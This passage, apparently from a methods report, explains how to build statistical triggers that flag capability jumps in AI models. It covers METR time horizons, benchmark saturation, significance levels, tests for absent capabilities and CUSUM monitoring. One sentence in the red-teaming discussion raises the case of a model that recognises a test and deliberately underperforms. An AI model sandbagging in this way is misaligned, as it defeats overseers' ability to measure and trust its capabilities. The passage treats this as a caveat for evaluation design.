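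METR's time-horizon estimates for three successive models became less certain. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval at that point as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. That month, METR added a warning to its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use.

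The intervals extend much further upwards than downwards because of how METR calculates them. It repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. Some samples leave out most of the long tasks that the model failed. The curve fitted to those samples reaches 50% only at much longer task lengths, so the estimated horizon can be several days.

### What METR's checks of its own method found

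In March 2026, METR tested how much its horizon estimates depended on its modelling choices, focusing on Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the limit of the suite. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, nearly doubled. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

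Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used one slope for all models, and it put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Errors in the task lengths also affect the horizon. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Because of these errors, the longest listed lengths are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

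The choice of tasks had an equally large effect. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from four machine-learning optimisation tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts at them, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

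Whether Opus 4.6 looks like a capability jump depends on these four tasks. Anthropic released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at METR's doubling time of 131 days, the expected gain over that period is 1.5-fold. A rise from about 5 hours to 12 is a 2.4-fold gain, well above the trend. On the private tasks alone, the gain is between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold, which is on trend. An evaluator could defend the claim that Opus 4.6 is much better than Opus 4.5 at optimisation tasks, but the evidence for a jump in general software ability is weak.

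### Hours are not equal steps

A tenfold rise in the time horizon may also reflect a small or a large gain in ability, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain. A trigger set at a tenfold rise would treat the two alike.

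Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better, so there is no sound basis for calling a gain large or small. If this is right, an evaluator can only say that a rise is larger than expected on a particular scale. This limits the idea of a capability jump but doesn't make it useless. Stretching the scale a little may remove a gradual bend in a trend, but removing a sharp step between two neighbouring models requires stretching or squeezing the scale sharply at exactly that point, and there is seldom an independent reason to do that.

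Trends over several years are more reliable than single horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while individual horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, for example, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same.

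The same cancellation reduces the error in the ratio between two successive horizons, and METR says comparisons between models are somewhat less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. But errors that mainly affect the longest tasks don't cancel. Those tasks matter most for the newest model, and their lengths are also the most likely to be estimated rather than measured.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

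METR published a major update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

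The new suite also has a floor. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Unless the staff also grade the designs on a scale, the first successes may look sudden even if the designs had been improving all along, as with other all-or-nothing scores.

### Joining several tests into one index

A combined index lets evaluators replace saturated tests while keeping one scale. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Such an index uses all the scores together to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the sets of tests they take overlap.

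Two tests with a slope of 1 are enough to show how the link works:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Model 3 | 98% | 73% |

Model 2 scores 88% on the easy test, which places it two units above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, which places it one unit below. The hard test is therefore three units harder than the easy one. Model 3 scores 73% on the hard test, which places it one unit above that test's difficulty and makes it four units better than Model 1. Comparing Models 1 and 3 this way doesn't require a test that suits both.

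The link adds its own error. If both tests have 100 questions, the standard error of the three-unit gap between them is about 0.4. Model 3's lead over Model 1, calculated through this link, has a standard error of about 0.5. Adding more models that score in the middle of both tests reduces the error if their errors are independent.

Leaked answers can break that condition. Suppose they make Model 2 look half a unit better on the easy test. The hard test then seems half a unit harder than it is, and every later model placed using it seems half a unit better than it is. This is a practical concern because Zhu found that most of the benchmarks connecting older and newer models showed signs of bias.

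An index can hide jumps in single skills, as any average can, and its units have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe the second problem as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks, whereas METR's hours are easier to interpret but depend on one suite of tasks.

Some forecasters try to get both advantages by converting index points into hours. Naam (2026) compared such conversions with what OpenAI and Google had reported about AI's performance on their internal work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than benchmark tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the conversion. Either way, a horizon calculated from an index is a poor substitute for a measured one when a test has no tasks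 hard enough for the model.

### Testing whether the trend has changed

A combined index makes it possible to ask whether progress in general has sped up. The usual approach is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break date:

index = a + b × time + c × (time since the break, or zero before it)

The evaluator then tests whether c, the change in slope, differs from zero. If the evaluator chose the break date by looking at the data, a false positive is more likely, because they have in effect run one test for every possible date. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The chance is lower here because neighbouring break dates give similar results, but the test still needs a stricter cut-off than usual.

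Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI links the change to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and to greater use of reinforcement learning. It warns that the estimates from before 2023, which help determine the rate before April 2024, are very uncertain.

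The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate that Faisal reported in November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

A second possible break concerns Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used access to internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, which excludes an unchanged rate. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because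 Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The main dispute is about the shape of the change. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a step at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. dprkay also notes that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. The index may also favour straight lines, since benchmark designers write new tests in response to new models.

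A step and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. A one-off step of 5 points and a doubling of the slope would both put it 10 points higher after four months. After six months, the index would be up 12.5 points with the step and 15 with the steeper slope, a difference that wide error bars easily hide. After a year, the gains would be 20 and 30 points, but the evaluator needs an expected gain for the next model well before then. Over two months, the expected gain is still 2.5 points if the change was a step, but 5 if the slope has doubled. An evaluator who keeps using the old trend after a real change in slope will see a jump in nearly every new model, so it is safer to calculate the expected gain both ways and report whether the new model exceeds both.

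### Staying within a test's range

Before testing a new model, evaluators should state the range in which the test is informative. For a test with right-or-wrong answers, 20% to 80% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling is a cautious choice, because precision throughout that range is almost as good as in the middle. A large test can justify a wider range. For a time horizon, the range ends where the suite has too few long tasks to bring the curve down, which METR put at 16 hours for its previous suite. Evaluators can also refit the curve without the few most influential tasks. If the estimate moves as much as it did for Opus 4.6, the test is close to its limit.

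When a score is beyond the test's range, the evaluator should report a bound. A model that answers 97 of 100 questions correctly has a Wilson interval from about 92% to 99%. With a slope of 1, this puts its ability between 2.4 and 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, so the evaluator should report "at least 2.4". This bound can be enough to show that a model has passed a fixed threshold. But if the old and new models are both above the range, the size of the rise is unknown, and the evaluator should not record it as zero.

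Treating a bound as a measurement can also create a spurious jump later. Suppose the horizons of four successive models are 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. The old suite can only show that the third model's horizon is at least 16 hours, but the evaluator records it as 16, then measures the fourth model on a new suite. The recorded series is 8, 16, 16, 64, which shows a stall and then a fourfold jump, even though the horizon doubled each time. The evaluator can prevent this by also testing the third model on the new suite.

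The harder test therefore has to be ready before scores on the old one reach its limit, while some models still score within the range of both. A good candidate is a test on which the current best model scores 10 to 30%, since its successors will then pass through the middle of the range, where scores are informative. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise or retire a benchmark, and refreshing its questions regularly.

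If horizons double every 3.6 months, a suite that measures reliably up to four times the current best horizon will last about seven months. Building the next suite can take much of that time, because people have to attempt the long tasks too. Even in METR's previous suite, 29% of the tasks had no valid human times, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

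## Choosing the statistical standard for a trigger

After the earlier checks, an evaluator has a corrected score increase and an estimate of its random error. A trigger turns these into a decision, so whoever writes it has to specify how strong the evidence must be before it fires. The 5% significance level common in science is a poor default because real jumps are probably rare and a miss may do far more or far less harm than a false alarm.

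### The null hypothesis

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the data must contradict before the test reports an effect. When researchers compare two models, the null hypothesis is usually that they are equally good. Since a jump has to exceed the expected gain, the null hypothesis for a trigger should be

true rise ≤ expected gain + margin

The margin is the largest surplus over the expected gain that is too small to act on. Without it, a very large test would make a surplus of half a point statistically significant. The test is one-sided, because a smaller rise than expected calls for no notice. Its statistic is

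z = (observed rise − expected gain − margin)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ is the standard error of the observed rise and SE₂ that of the expected gain. The trigger fires at the 5% level if z is above 1.645, and at the 1% level if it is above 2.33.

SE₂ is easy to forget. The expected gain is a forecast, and individual models scatter around any trend, however many questions the test has. In the earlier 400-question example, the expected gain was 10 points and the paired standard error was 2.5. If the forecast has a standard error of 2 points, the combined standard error is √(2.5² + 2²), or 3.2 points. With a margin of 3 points and a 1% significance level, the observed rise must exceed 10 + 3 + 2.33 × 3.2, or about 20 points. The earlier calculation, which treated the expected gain as exact and had no margin, required only 15.

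The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, which is false if the old model's score enters both. Suppose the expected gain is simply the previous gain. The surplus is then

(new − old) − (old − older) = new − 2 × old + older

If the old model had an unlucky run, the observed rise is too large and the expected gain too small, and both errors make a false alarm more likely. When the three scores have independent errors of equal variance, the variance of the surplus is six times that of a single score, but the formula gives four times. If all three models answered the same questions, the evaluator can calculate new − 2 × old + older for each question and take the standard error of the average, which accounts for the overlap.

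Neither standard error accounts for systematic errors, such as the wording effects of up to 15 points that Jo and Wilson found. The margin is large enough to allow for small systematic errors, but not one of 15 points.

### Why most alarms at the 5% level are false

If evaluators give 20 new models 10 tests each in a year, they make 200 comparisons. When there are no real jumps, a trigger at the 5% level produces up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms on average. The average is 10 if every true rise is exactly at the limit of the null hypothesis, and lower if some rises are smaller.

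Now let 1% of the comparisons, or two a year, be real jumps. A test with 80% power catches 1.6 of them on average. The other 198 comparisons produce 9.9 false alarms, so only 1.6 of 11.5 alarms, or 14%, are true. In general,

share of alarms that are true = P × power/(P × power + (1 − P) × α)

where P is the share of comparisons that are real jumps and α is the false-positive rate. Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) applies the same reasoning to scientific results: the chance that a finding is true depends on how likely it was beforehand and on the study's power, as well as on the significance level.

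A stricter test, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 60% power, can raise the share of true alarms. So can a sensitive screen (5% false-positive rate, 90% power) followed by an independent confirmation test (1% false-positive rate, 90% power) for every model the screen flags. The trigger fires only if both tests find a jump, so the combined power is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%.

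| Design | Real jumps caught, out of 2 a year | False alarms a year | True alarms if 1% of comparisons are jumps | True alarms if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% level, 80% power | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% | 46% |
| One test, 0.1% level, 60% power | 1.2 | 0.2 | 86% | 97% |
| Screen, then confirmation | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% | 99% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on P, which nobody knows precisely. The two repairs work well at both values of P, while the 5% test does badly at both.

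The stricter test needs more questions. If an evaluator kept the original test and only lowered the significance level to 0.1%, its power would fall from 80% to 27%. Raising the power to 60% would take about 1.8 times as many questions.

Even a strict trigger gives weak evidence when a result barely crosses the threshold. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated that a result of exactly p = 0.001 in a well-powered experiment favours a real effect by almost 100 to 1. If the prior probability is 10%, the risk that the effect is not real is still 8%. If the prior probability is 1%, the odds start at 99 to 1 against a jump, so the same result makes a jump about as likely as not. The 86% figure is an average over all alarms, including those far beyond the threshold. A notice should therefore report the size of the surplus and its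 interval as well as that the trigger fired.

### Screening first and confirming later

Two-stage testing also takes fewer questions on average. If the evaluator assumes the paired noise of a test near 50% and wants to detect a surplus 8 points above the margin, the screen takes about 335 questions and the confirmation about 510. The evaluator runs the confirmation on only about 12 of the 200 comparisons, so the average is about 365 questions per comparison. A single test with the same combined error rates would need about 680 for each comparison.

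The confirmation result must be analyzed separately from the screening result, because models can pass the screen through luck as well as ability. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a model whose true gain is at the limit of the null hypothesis and that passes a 5% screen will, on average, score about 5 points above that limit by chance alone. Pooling the two sets of results would let this chance surplus affect the final decision.

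The 94% figure assumes that the two tests go wrong independently, which leaked answers would prevent. Suppose leaks affect 2% of the comparisons without a real jump, or about four a year, and always raise the score enough to pass. If both tests draw on the leaked material, all four cases pass both. The trigger then produces about 4.1 false alarms and 1.6 true ones a year, and the share of true alarms falls from 94% to 28%. Adding more questions from the same source would not help.

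A shared harness has the same effect. If the new model scores higher because its harness handles errors better, it will also score higher on a fresh set of tasks in that harness. The confirmation should therefore use questions the developer has never had and rerun the old model under the new model's conditions. Preferably, a different team should run it.

### Many skills tested at once

A developer may test one model for 20 dangerous skills and notify a regulator if any of them shows a jump. If the tests are independent and each uses a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

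The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% across 20 skills, each test has to use a level of 0.05%. For 80% power, each test then needs only about 1.7 times as many questions as a single test at the 1% level.

Bonferroni can miss a moderate improvement in several skills. The Simes test ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with 2α/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. If three skills have p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, Bonferroni detects no jump at the 5% level because none is below 0.0167. The Simes test does detect one, because the second-smallest value, 0.03, is below its threshold of 0.033. This result shows only that at least one skill has jumped, not which one. That may be enough to start an investigation, but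 a hospital deciding what to patch needs to know which skill it is.

The correction for multiple testing must count every test that could have set off the trigger, including those the developer ran but did not report. A company that runs 20 tests and publishes only the one showing the smallest change can hide a real jump just as easily as a critic can find a spurious jump by searching through 20 tests.

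### How many tasks a trigger needs

Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference. Adapted to a one-sided trigger, the formula is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × variance/δ²

where z_α is the cut-off for the chosen level, z_β depends on the power (0.84 for 80%), and δ is the surplus above the margin that the test should detect. With one answer per question and pass rates near 50%, Wang's rule puts the paired variance at about 0.25. To detect an 8-point surplus at the 1% level with 80% power, the evaluator needs

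n = (2.33 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.08² ≈ 390 tasks

Many agent tests are smaller. With 150 tasks, the standard error is 4.1 points and the power falls to about 36%, so the trigger would miss nearly two out of three jumps of this size. For 80% power with 150 tasks, the surplus would have to be about 13 points.

Miller's example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference at the two-sided 5% level, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The example assumes a variance of 1/9 and no prediction noise, and using Wang's variance would more than double the number of questions needed.

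The variance is smaller when the two models disagree less often. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering methods, illustrates this with two gains measured on the same number of questions. The 3.0-point gain was more informative than the 3.5-point gain because the systems behind the smaller gain seldom gave different results. If an old and a new model disagree on only 15% of tasks instead of 25%, about 235 tasks are enough to detect the 8-point surplus.

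All these numbers treat the expected gain as exact. Uncertainty about it raises them quickly, because detecting 8 points under this standard requires a combined standard error of at most 2.5 points:

| Standard error of the expected gain | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 390 |
| 1 point | 465 |
| 1.5 points | 605 |
| 2 points | 1,050 |
| More than 2.5 points | No number is enough |

A developer with only three or four earlier models to extrapolate from could easily be in the last row. Adding tasks doesn't help in that case, so the evaluator has to find a better baseline, accept a higher error rate or look only for larger jumps.

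Evaluators can test the trigger before relying on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples of the same model, so any difference it detects is a false positive. The method that paper adapts also included positive controls, which are cases where the test should find an effect. A trigger at the 1% level with no margin and an expected gain of zero should fire in about 1% of same-model comparisons. If it fires in 5%, the standard errors are too small or the grader is unstable. This check doesn't measure the quality of the trend forecast, because it doesn't use the forecast.

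### A result that is not significant

A trigger that does not fire does not show that there was no jump. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

A silent trigger is stronger evidence against a jump when the trigger has more power. With 150 tasks, the trigger stays silent in 64% of cases with an 8-point surplus and in 99% of cases at the limit of the null hypothesis. Silence therefore multiplies the odds of a jump by 0.64/0.99, or about 0.65, which would lower a 50% probability of a jump to 39%. With 390 tasks, silence multiplies the odds by 0.2 and would lower the same 50% to 17%.

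In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), one coding model's results rose by 27.6 points when the wording of its feedback changed. The experiment had 36 tasks, and even with 13 repeats it could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more for that model. The paper therefore concludes that the experiment can neither show nor rule out an effect of 27.6 points.

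To claim that there was no jump, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, one of the remedies Halsey recommends. Its null hypothesis, the reverse of the trigger's, is that the surplus is at least 8 points. The evaluator rejects it if the upper confidence limit of the surplus is below 8. With 150 tasks and a one-sided 95% limit, this requires an estimated surplus below 1.3 points, while the trigger fires at the 1% level above 9.5 points. An estimate between 1.3 and 9.5 points supports neither conclusion. With 390 tasks, this range shrinks to between 3.8 and 5.9 points.

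A trigger should therefore have three possible outcomes: a jump, no jump of the stated size, and undecided. If "undecided" counts as "no jump", a company can avoid notification by running a small test.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Some safety claims concern a model's level of ability rather than a rise in it, such as the claim that a model cannot carry out a certain attack. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at ICML 2026) treats such claims as a one-sided test. The null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold p₀, and the evaluator must reject it to conclude that the capability is absent. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent.

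The exact test uses the binomial distribution, so it works even with very few successes. With no successes at all, it is the exact version of the earlier 3/n rule. For a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

One success in those 299 trials defeats the claim. A test that allows one success needs 473 trials, and one that allows two needs 628. These longer tests are less likely to fail a safe model. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test that allows no successes. Its chance of failing the 473-trial test is about 8%.

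Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. They also provide Bonferroni and Simes corrections for claims about several capabilities. With Bonferroni, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that ten capabilities all have success rates below 1% needs 528 trials of each without a success, instead of the 299 needed for a single capability.

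Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same figure of 299 for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, and excluding 0.01% takes 29,956. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined are large enough to exclude a 1% rate, but none is large enough to exclude 0.1%. These numbers count every prompt as an independent trial, which overstates the evidence from suites built from a few templates.

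Comparing two models with rare successes takes far more trials than certifying one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power requires about 3,700 prompts per model at the one-sided 5% level. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes the same number. A trigger based on a doubling of a very low success rate is therefore impractical for most agent tests, and an absolute threshold or a test of the intermediate steps is a better choice.

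The figure of 299 also depends on what counts as a trial. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial because the messages are not independent.

A clean result is also weak evidence if the procedure would have missed the capability anyway. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often the procedure brings it out. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a test campaign provokes harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign provokes no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead provokes harm from 85% of acceptable models, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The result would be weaker still if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

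For these reasons, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but better prompts or tools may bring out more. The 299 trials put an upper limit on the success rate with one harness and one kind of task, but not on what a determined attacker could get out of the same model.

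### Stopping a test early

When each trial takes hours, evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But checking an ordinary p-value along the way and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate. With a nominal level of 5%, five equally spaced checks raise it to about 14%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true.

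A sequential test accounts for repeated checks. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific hypotheses. After each trial, the evaluator multiplies a running ratio by the probability of the new result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The test ends when the ratio is large or small enough.

For a claim of absence, the hypotheses could be a success rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1%. Each failed attempt multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or 1.009. Each success multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the evaluator declares the capability absent when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of doing so wrongly is at most 1/20, or 5%. Reaching 20 takes 332 attempts if none succeeds. One success delays the decision by about 254 attempts, unless it comes so early that the evaluator gives up on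 the claim.

The plan that tolerates one success almost always needs 473 attempts. If the model's true success rate is 0.1%, the sequential test finishes after 332 attempts in 72% of cases. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the capability is absent, their sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees.

More recent methods extend the idea to cases where the evaluator also uses earlier results to choose the next task. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as a bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, so a bettor who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100, no matter when they stop. A trigger that fires when the bettor's holdings reach 100 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

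Zhou, Vossler and colleagues used such bets to look for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs badly, and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. An auditor who picks tasks because they look revealing can't use them to estimate average performance, so this method is better for detecting a dangerous weakness or skill than for measuring how far a score rose. Passing such an audit also doesn't certify the whole system unless the auditor's strategy is strong enough to find any failure that exists.

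### Adding up small surpluses

A trigger applied to each model separately can miss fast progress made in small steps. If every new model beats its expected gain by one standard error, the total excess soon becomes remarkable even though no single result is.

Factories solve this problem with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. The evaluator expresses each model's surplus over the expected gain in standard errors, y, subtracts an allowance k, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

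Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5, which suits shifts of about one standard error, and h = 5. The allowance k serves as the margin, since surpluses smaller than k do not accumulate.

In this example, the expected gain is 5 points per model and the standard error of each surplus is 2.5 points:

| Model | Gain | Surplus | y | Running total |
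|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 3 points | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7 points | 2 points | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10 points | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 9 points | 4 points | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 8 points | 3 points | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 10 points | 5 points | 2.0 | 5.8 |

No value of y reaches 2.33, so a trigger at the 1% level never fires. The chart signals at the sixth model, by which time the score is 22 points above the trend.

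*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares the CUSUM with a chart that reacts only to single results more than three standard deviations from the mean. The numbers are the average number of observations before a signal:

| True shift | Single-result chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
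| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM catches a small lasting shift about four times as fast as the single-result chart, with fewer false alarms. The single-result chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so quality engineers often run both, according to the chapter. Starting the CUSUM's total at h/2 instead of zero, called a head start, shortens the wait for a shift of one standard deviation from 10 observations to about 6. Even six models can be a long wait if a developer releases only two or three a year. Testing intermediate versions shortens the wait if the evaluator has an expected gain for each.

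These waiting times are calculated for independent observations from a process with a known mean. Successive gains are not independent, because a lucky score raises one gain and lowers the next. The two errors largely cancel in the running total, so test noise causes false alarms less often than the table suggests.

An error in the expected gain accumulates with each model. If the true trend is 7 points per model and the evaluator expects 5, every ordinary model adds 2 points of false surplus. The allowance removes only 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 points, so the chart will eventually give a signal without any acceleration. Updating the expected gain after each model would prevent this, but it would also hide a real acceleration. Gains of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points each exceed the previous one by 1 point, yet together they are 10 points above a steady gain of 5. The evaluator should therefore keep the expected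 gain constant for a stated period and treat a signal as a reason to examine both the expected gain and the models.

Hospitals that use these charts also distinguish between a signal and its cause. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a maternity unit where 27 newborns had low health scores in a year, ten more than expected. The chart showed that the rate had risen, but only an investigation could show why, and the study advises first checking whether the data are accurate.

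### Setting error rates from costs

*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* sets out a way to weigh false alarms against misses by their costs:

expected cost = (1 − P) × α × cost of a false alarm + P × (1 − power) × cost of a miss

The trigger minimises this cost if it fires whenever the evidence favours a jump by more than

(1 − P)/P × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss

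With P = 1%, the evidence must favour a jump by 99 to 1 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any evidence in favour of a jump is enough. The next table applies the rule to the 390-task test and an 8-point surplus, again with 200 comparisons a year.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best significance level | Power | False alarms a year | True alarms |
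|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.12% | 55% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 times | 1% | 80% | 2 | 44% |
| 100 times | 6% | 94% | 11 | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 20% | 99% | 39 | 5% |

A 1% significance level with 80% power is about right if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A level near 5% can be right only for someone willing to investigate seven alarms to find one real jump.

Kaur derives the same rule for decisions to release a model. Under this rule, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should demand evidence that favors safety by 100 to 1. If no trial produces harm, it takes 915 trials to show to this standard that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 9,204 to show that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

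The case for a low bar is that some misses cause irreversible harm, such as an attack on a hospital that a warning came too late to prevent. The notifier can, by contrast, withdraw a false alarm. When the worst miss is that much more harmful than a false alarm, the formula supports acting on weak evidence.

The formula assumes people respond to every alarm, but they may ignore some if most are false, which is the case for a high bar. Suppose recipients act on every alarm when 82% are true, but on only a third when 14% are true. The strict trigger in the first row then leads to action on 55% of real jumps, while the sensitive one in the third row leads to action on a third of 94%, or 31%. These response rates are invented, and if recipients acted on two thirds of the sensitive trigger's alarms, it would lead to action on more real jumps (63%) than the strict one. Whoever sets the bar should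 therefore find out how recipients respond to false alarms.

False alarms mostly burden the company, and misses mostly harm outsiders, so a company that sets its own error rates will tend to require stronger evidence for a trigger than the public would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders tolerate unnecessary audits more readily, while others would rather accept that some dangerous systems escape close scrutiny.

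Much of the disagreement disappears if different alarms lead to different actions. Astronomers take this approach when they search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis* describes two classes of public alert. Low-significance alerts go out automatically, and up to ten a day from searches for colliding objects may be false. Significant alerts from these searches have an estimated false-alarm rate of one a month, after a correction for running several searches at once. Only significant alerts get a human review, which confirms or retracts them within a day.

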